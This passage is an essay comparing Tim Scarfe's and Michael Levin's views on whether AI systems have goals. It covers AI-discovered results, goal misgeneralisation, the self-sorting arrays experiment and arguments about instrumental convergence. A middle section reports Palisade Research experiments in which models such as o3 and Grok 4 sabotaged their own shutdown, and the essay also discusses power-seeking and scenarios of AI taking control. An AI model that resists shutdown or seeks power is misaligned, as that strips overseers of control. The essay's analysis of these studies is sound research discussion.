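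DeepMind published a counterexample at about the same time. Its FunSearch program used a language model to write short programs, scored each one automatically, and prompted the model to improve on the best. One of the problems it worked on was the cap set problem, which resembles the card game Set. In that game each card has four features with three possible values each, and players look for trios in which each feature is either the same on all three cards or different on all three. The largest collection without such a trio has 20 of the 81 cards. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and FunSearch found a collection of 512, beating the previous record of 496.

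AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, works in a similar way on larger programs. It found a method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, the best previous one that also works on matrices split into blocks, takes 49. The saving grows with matrix size. Multiplying two 16-by-16 matrices takes 48² = 2,304 multiplications instead of 49² = 2,401, because each matrix is a four-by-four grid of four-by-four matrices.

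By January 2026 Scarfe accepted results like these as new. Budd and Scarfe write that such systems have definitely taught mathematicians something. They give most of the credit to the external checker, which keeps the language model grounded in the problem. This reasonably explains why the method works, but the method adds a search towards a set goal to a language model, so by Scarfe's own later evidence the earlier claim was wrong.

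Budd and Scarfe still thought little of language models that reason without such a checker. They quoted the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's verdict that these models had "told us nothing profound we didn't know already". His verdict covered results up to then, not what later models might do.

One of their examples is the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems. Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI judged that only the remaining problem required creativity and abstraction. This kind of evidence goes out of date quickly, and even if we accept it, it is about models working alone. Scarfe's claim in the essay was about a model with search added, as in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve.

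Scarfe could point to the words "paradigmatically new" and reply that beating an old record does not found a new field. But Budd and Scarfe's own essay makes that reply hard to defend. They adopt the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between exploring an existing space of ideas and transforming it, and agree with her that exploration makes up most human creative work and wins Nobel Prizes. If exploration doesn't produce new knowledge, it follows that most scientists don't produce any.

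Their better reply is the "supervisor illusion", in which an expert's precise questions and rejection of bad drafts account for much of an AI system's success, but observers credit the machine. This is a fair warning about many demonstrations, but it fits FunSearch less well, because a program, not an expert, rejected the bad drafts. People still chose the problem and the rule for scoring answers. Stanley thinks the hard part of discovery is noticing what is interesting, and solving other people's problems doesn't test that.

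### Where Levin comes in

Scarfe wrote the Substack essay after his first interview with Levin and about ten months before the second. In it he builds on Friston, Ramstead, Dennett and Stanley, so there is no good reason to read it as a response to Levin.

The nearest link in time is the January 2024 episode with Friston and Pitliya. Machine Learning Street Talk lists a video of Levin on collective intelligence among the episode's references, along with material on carcinisation, Stanley, Dennett and the philosopher Philip Goff, all of which also come up in the essay. The list also includes *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020), by Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues, including Levin. They trained a small neural network to serve as the rule for every cell in a grid. Each cell responds only to its neighbours, yet a single starting cell grows into a picture of a lizard, and with suitable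 training the lizard grows back after someone erases part of it.

Either man could use this example to support his view. No cell contains a plan of the lizard, as Scarfe would expect, but the cells together reach the same end after different kinds of damage, as Levin would expect. The researchers did have a goal, though, because they trained the network to match a target picture.

The reading list shows that the programme considered Levin's work relevant to agency within weeks of the essay. A November 2026 episode with the AI researcher Joscha Bach also included a discussion of Levin's idea that the growth of a body and the working of a mind may share an algorithm. Neither the list nor the episode shows that Scarfe took any step of his argument from Levin, or that he accepts that tissues have goals.

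### How Scarfe's stated view has moved

In the summer of 2023, Scarfe mainly objected that claims about existential risk lacked evidence. He and David Foster, who wrote a textbook on generative AI, recorded a commentary on that June's Munk debate in Toronto. In the debate, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat. Scarfe and Foster thought that Tegmark had given no credible account of how extinction would happen, and that Bengio was speculating when he predicted that machines would try to preserve themselves. They also found Yann LeCun's case for the other side too general.

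The Substack essay, published about six months later, made a bolder objection. Experiments on AI systems could in principle have supplied the evidence that Scarfe and Foster found missing, but if goals are a fiction, as the essay argues, no experiment could ever find one.

Scarfe's writing from 2026 is more cautious. Budd and Scarfe leave open whether AI could one day be truly creative, and they treat agency as something people have in varying amounts and can lose, for instance to an employer whose objectives they follow. They neither repeat nor withdraw the claim that goals are a fiction, but they link intelligence less closely to goals. Intelligence and agency evolved together in animals, they write, but "artificial intelligence need not be agentic". That is hard to reconcile with the essay's view that the two are entangled, and it gives a different reason not to worry, since a capable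 machine might have no aims at all. Developers can still build one that does, and they have commercial reasons to.

Scarfe's guests in 2026 included METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete; Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden goals; and Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI systems with goals of their own may take control from people. All of them treat an AI's goals or its ability to act independently as something to investigate or forecast. Scarfe hosted them, as he had hosted Friston and Levin, but inviting guests and asking them searching questions does not commit him to their opinions.

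## Where the two views part over AI

Levin and Scarfe both judge talk of goals by how useful it is to an observer, but they draw different conclusions about AI. Scarfe thinks this view undermines the argument that AI poses an existential risk, whereas Levin thinks people need to learn what goals their machines will turn out to have.

### If goals are only descriptions

Scarfe's case is strongest for new situations. An observer attributes a goal to a system based on its past behaviour, which usually fits several goals. Researchers trained a small neural network to steer a cartoon mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which during training was always in or near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse sometimes ran to the corner anyway. Until then, "it wants the cheese" had been an excellent description. The argument for existential risk depends on a description that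 stays accurate for much longer, from an AI's development in the laboratory until it has great power.

A description that predicts a system's behaviour also predicts the harm it may do, even if the description is a fiction. When a description fails, that does not show the system is safe. The mouse that ignored the cheese, for example, still went somewhere its trainers did not intend.

The mouse also gives a reason to doubt that goals exist only in the observer's mind. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini and colleagues found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese's position. By changing the values in those channels, they could partly control where the mouse went. Scarfe can still say that "goal" is only our word for those numbers, but an engineer can find and edit them. The network also pursued different goals in different mazes,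 which fits his view that real systems are messier than a single fixed aim would suggest.

Scarfe put his view of goals to Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture. Jacques Ludik, who summarised Scarfe's essay for Sapiens, gives only Scarfe's side of that discussion. MLST's *Connor Leahy* (2024) has a seven-minute chapter on agency, but the published notes list topics, such as the relation between agency and power, and don't include any answer from Leahy on whether goals are fictions.

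Leahy's argument in an earlier debate, which Scarfe chaired in 2023, suggests how he could answer. He told the programmer George Hotz that, of all the things a system could want and all the ways of getting them, a large share involve gaining more options. The claim is about routes to outcomes, so it would still hold if "want" turned out to be shorthand. Hotz doubted that powerful optimisers seek power by default, and attributed the human desire for power mostly to evolution. He later accepted that some would seek it, but asked whether they would get it with so many people trying to stop them. This objection is stronger than Scarfe's because it concerns what an AI will manage to do, not what we should call it.

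Experiments can settle some disputes about which description is right, such as whether a model that resists shutdown wants to survive or is trying to finish its job. In 2025, Palisade Research gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when it was told to allow the shutdown. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind made it clear that the shutdown took priority over the maths, o3 stopped interfering, so "it was trying to finish the job" was the better description. Palisade later found that some models, including Grok 4, sometimes interfered even when the instruction was explicit, so this description may not fit other models.

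Scarfe's instrumentalism is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of what an AI will pursue in conditions nobody has tested. But it does not reduce the risk, because forecasts that the AI will behave well are just as uncertain.

### An array that sorts itself

The 2024 interview ended with a discussion of agency in AI, and the episode cites an experiment on sorting algorithms, which are among the simplest programs that students learn to write. A sorting algorithm normally has access to a whole list of numbers and moves them into order. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, let each number move itself. In their version of an algorithm called Bubble sort, nothing directs the row as a whole. Each number compares itself with its immediate neighbours and swaps places with the one on its left if it is smaller than that one, or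 with the one on its right if it is larger.

The example here is the row 2 5 1 3 4. Zhang and colleagues measure progress by "sortedness", the percentage of numbers that are larger than the one before, with the first always counted. The last column below instead shows the number of pairs, adjacent or not, that are in the wrong order.

| Move | Row | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
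| Start | 2 5 1 3 4 | 80% | 4 |
| 1 passes 5 | 2 1 5 3 4 | 60% | 3 |
| 1 passes 2 | 1 2 5 3 4 | 80% | 2 |
| 5 passes 3 | 1 2 3 5 4 | 80% | 1 |
| 5 passes 4 | 1 2 3 4 5 | 100% | 0 |

If the 5 is broken so that it never starts a swap but can still be moved by one, the row still sorts, because the 1, 3 and 4 can each start the swap that takes them past it. One such number can never block a Bubble row, since every pair of neighbours contains at least one working number. The experiments averaged zero errors with one broken number and 2.64 with three.

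If the 5 can't move at all, the 1 is stuck behind it and the row stays at 2 5 1 3 4. Another algorithm, Selection sort, works better with this kind of damage, probably because its numbers can jump over the obstacle by swapping with distant ones. With three immovable numbers, it averaged 2.91 errors, against 5.37 for Bubble sort. Zhang and colleagues found that all their self-moving versions made fewer errors than the traditional ones.

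They were more struck by backtracking. In the table, sortedness falls from 80% to 60% before it recovers. They call this delayed gratification and connect it with William James's contrast between Romeo and the iron filings. In Bubble rows, their index of delayed gratification rose from 0.24 with no broken numbers to 0.37 with three. For a third algorithm, Insertion sort, it rose from 1.1 to 1.19, and for Selection it had no clear trend. They conclude that Bubble and Insertion rows backtrack more when they meet an obstacle, although no number has instructions for dealing with a broken neighbour or checking whether a move has helped.

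The table's last column suggests a duller interpretation, which Zhang and colleagues don't discuss. Each Bubble swap puts one neighbouring pair in order and leaves the relative order of every other pair unchanged. It reduces the number of wrongly ordered pairs by exactly one, with or without broken numbers, and the same is true of Insertion. By that measure, neither kind of row ever becomes less sorted. The rise in the researchers' index with damage still needs explaining, but it isn't good evidence that the row moves away from its goal in order to reach it.

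Zhang and colleagues also mixed numbers that followed different algorithms. No number had information about which algorithm its neighbours followed, yet numbers of the same type clustered partway through the sort. The share of numbers next to one of their own type started at 0.5. In a mix of Bubble and Selection it peaked at 0.72, compared with 0.65 in a control where both "types" followed the same algorithm. It peaked at 0.69 for Selection and Insertion (control 0.57) and at 0.65 for Bubble and Insertion (control 0.61).

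Differences in speed may explain the clustering. Rows sorted by Selection needed about 1,100 swaps on average, and rows sorted by the other two algorithms needed about 2,450 to 2,500, so the fast numbers could have reached their places together while the slow ones lagged. The clustering was weakest in the mix of the two algorithms with nearly equal speeds. When Zhang and colleagues allowed repeated values, so that the final order no longer forced the clusters apart, the clusters lasted to the end only in the mixes with Selection. They accept that speed could be the explanation.

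Calling ascending order a "goal" adds a little to an account of the sorting, because it lets someone predict where an undamaged row will end from any start without tracing the swaps. But programmers chose the rules to produce that order. Clustering is a more interesting candidate for a goal because they didn't design the rules to produce it. Zhang and colleagues define a goal as a target state that a system can reach despite a range of challenges. To test whether clustering meets that definition, someone would have to scatter the clusters halfway through the sort and see whether they re-form more strongly than the difference in speed predicts. Until clustering passes that test, it is better described as a side effect.

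The experiment is still a useful warning about AI. Zhang and colleagues were surprised by what a very short program did, even though they could read every line of it. A large language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that are set during training rather than written by a person, so it could surprise its developers much more.

### Whose purpose does an AI agent serve?

Some philosophers who study agency agree with Scarfe that language models have no agency of their own. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) hold that an autonomous agent keeps itself in existence by its own activity, generates its own norms, and is the source of its interactions with the world. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions, and it dies if it stops feeding. A language model doesn't maintain itself, and its norms come from the people who train and use it. *Is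 the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework* (2025) draws a similar distinction, using "agentic" for semi-autonomous AI and "agential" for self-producing systems, which so far are all biological.

Levin fairly objects that self-production need not be the only way to come to have goals, even though living things got theirs that way. A definition that requires it settles the question about machines before anyone has run an experiment.

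In 2023, Scarfe described a user who steers every answer. That description no longer fits the agents developers now build, which work through long tasks with little supervision and choose most of the steps themselves.

He can reply that people still choose the tasks. That is true, but employees also work on tasks that other people chose, and few would conclude that employees have no agency. Budd and Scarfe allow in their 2026 essay that employees may have less agency.

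An agent can fail at a task because it lacks the skill or because it doesn't use the skill it has, so its success rate is a poor measure of its goal-directedness. Tom Everitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated the two causes in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They tested each model on the parts of a task, estimated how well it would do on the whole task if it fully used those abilities, and compared the estimate with its actual performance. The tasks involved gathering information, mental effort and carrying out a plan. Most models fell short of what their abilities allowed, and prompts meant to motivate them made only a moderate difference. Each model's shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that the test measures a property of the model rather than of one task.

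Levin would expect a shortfall of this kind from a system partway along a scale. It doesn't refute Scarfe, who can treat the score as a measure of how well the fiction fits. Scarfe built much of his case on Karl Friston's theory, but Friston now asks for more than a good fit. Friston and Constant (2026) propose that an agent's actions must rest on beliefs and desires, follow coherently from a model of the world, and have causes that an investigator can trace to the agent's internal states. They build a simulated agent for a T-shaped maze and use "prior preferences" as its desires.

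They also measure the agent's empowerment, or how much its choice of action determines what it will sense next. With two possible actions, empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit if each leads with certainty to a different result, and 0 if both lead to the same result. None of this shows that a language model qualifies as an agent, but it does make agency depend partly on what is inside the system. Scarfe's account includes no internal property to look for.

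### Skill, reach and content

Scarfe also denies the orthogonality thesis, because he thinks intelligence and goals are entangled. Levin distinguishes a system's skill at achieving its goals from the scale of those goals, which he calls its cognitive light cone. On his account, a cancer cell keeps its skill while its goals shrink.

That does not support Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, because reach is only the size of a goal and the thesis concerns its content, such as whether a very intelligent system could pursue paperclips as readily as peace. Two systems with identical light cones could have opposite goals for everyone inside them.

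Levin has come closer to Scarfe on content. In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022), Thomas Doctor, Levin and colleagues wrote that the size of an agent's goals "tightly links intelligence and compassion". They recommended the bodhisattva's vow, to seek awakening for the sake of all sentient life, as a design principle for AI. But if caring about a distant state only means working to change it, a machine trying to turn the Earth into paperclips would care about the whole planet. A large light cone is therefore not enough to make an agent compassionate.

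*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives some support to Scarfe's version, since it treats agency as central to the development of intelligence in both natural and artificial systems. But even if every intelligent system must have goals, those goals could still be terrible. Levin's distinction therefore gives little support to Bostrom's thesis or to Scarfe's denial of it. This is an inference from Levin's definitions, and he has not stated it himself.

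The distinction is more useful for instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals favour the same intermediate ones. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Richard Ngo limits the danger to agents that have final goals large enough in scale to benefit from things like resources, and that pursue those things even when this leads to extreme outcomes. Ngo adds that it isn't clear that advanced AI will be like this. *Investigating the Role of Agency in AI X-Risk* also leaves this open, with scenarios ranging from catastrophe by default to AI that remains a tool.

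A small example shows why scale matters. An agent must pick one of two doors. The first door leads to one outcome, and the second leads to three, from which the agent can choose later. If you know nothing about the agent's goals, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so the second door is the better choice three times in four. With 99 outcomes behind the second door, it is the better choice 99% of the time.

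J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) finds a bias of this sort towards choices that leave more choices open, and another towards preserving one's present desires. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, and concludes that the argument gives at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe. In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney sees some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but adds that you often can't tell which option brings more power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim is more useful for predicting what an agent will do if it has a good chance of near-total power.

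Light cones appear in neither argument, but the idea applies to both. If an agent's goals concern only the next ten minutes, outcomes it could choose tomorrow don't matter to it, and the second door loses its advantage. A developer who can't specify a system's goals exactly might still reduce the danger by limiting how far those goals extend. But customers pay for agents that can manage longer projects. A long task doesn't necessarily involve a far-reaching goal, but it gives the agent more reason to protect its future options.

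### Levin on AI risk and future minds

Levin takes the danger seriously. He, Zhang and Goldstein wrote that learning to predict and control the goals of collective systems, especially newly engineered ones, is likely to be "of existential importance" over the coming decades. Their examples include AI, swarms of robots and bioengineered tissues. They want estimates of agency to be accurate rather than simply low, because overestimating it wastes effort, while underestimating it can leave useful abilities undiscovered and lead to serious ethical lapses. Underestimating it is also a problem for AI safety, because a company that assumes its model has no aims has little reason to test for hidden ones.

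Looking well beyond language models, Levin expects people to share the world with cyborgs, synthetic organisms and hybrids of living and manufactured parts. He doesn't think a being's material or origin settles what kind of mind it has. His method leaves open the possibility, raised by Thought Economics in 2026, of an AI mind independent of biology. In a 2024 essay for the magazine *Noema*, he compared fears about AI with the old worry that our children will replace us without sharing our values. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because children inherit most of their nature from their parents and take years to grow up, whereas a company can copy an AI thousands of times in an afternoon.

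Levin does see a difference between today's computers and cells. Thoughtforms Life's recording of his talk *Biological and technological information processing* has a chapter on unreliable substrates and agency. In the sorting paper, he and his colleagues say the unreliability of living material drives evolution to produce problem-solvers, because a body has to work with parts that may fail. Engineers mostly build computers so that software never has to deal with a failing part. That could be a reason to expect less agency from present AI than from a flatworm, though the difference would be a matter of engineering and could change.

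Scarfe is more dismissive of the risk. The notes to the Leahy episode include a disclaimer that the hosts consider both the belief in existential risk from AI agents and the opposite movement to accelerate AI "quite extreme". If an AI agent did something harmful, Scarfe's account would direct attention first to the people who deployed it and the task they gave it. Researchers using Levin's method would block the agent's usual route and see which outcome it still reached.
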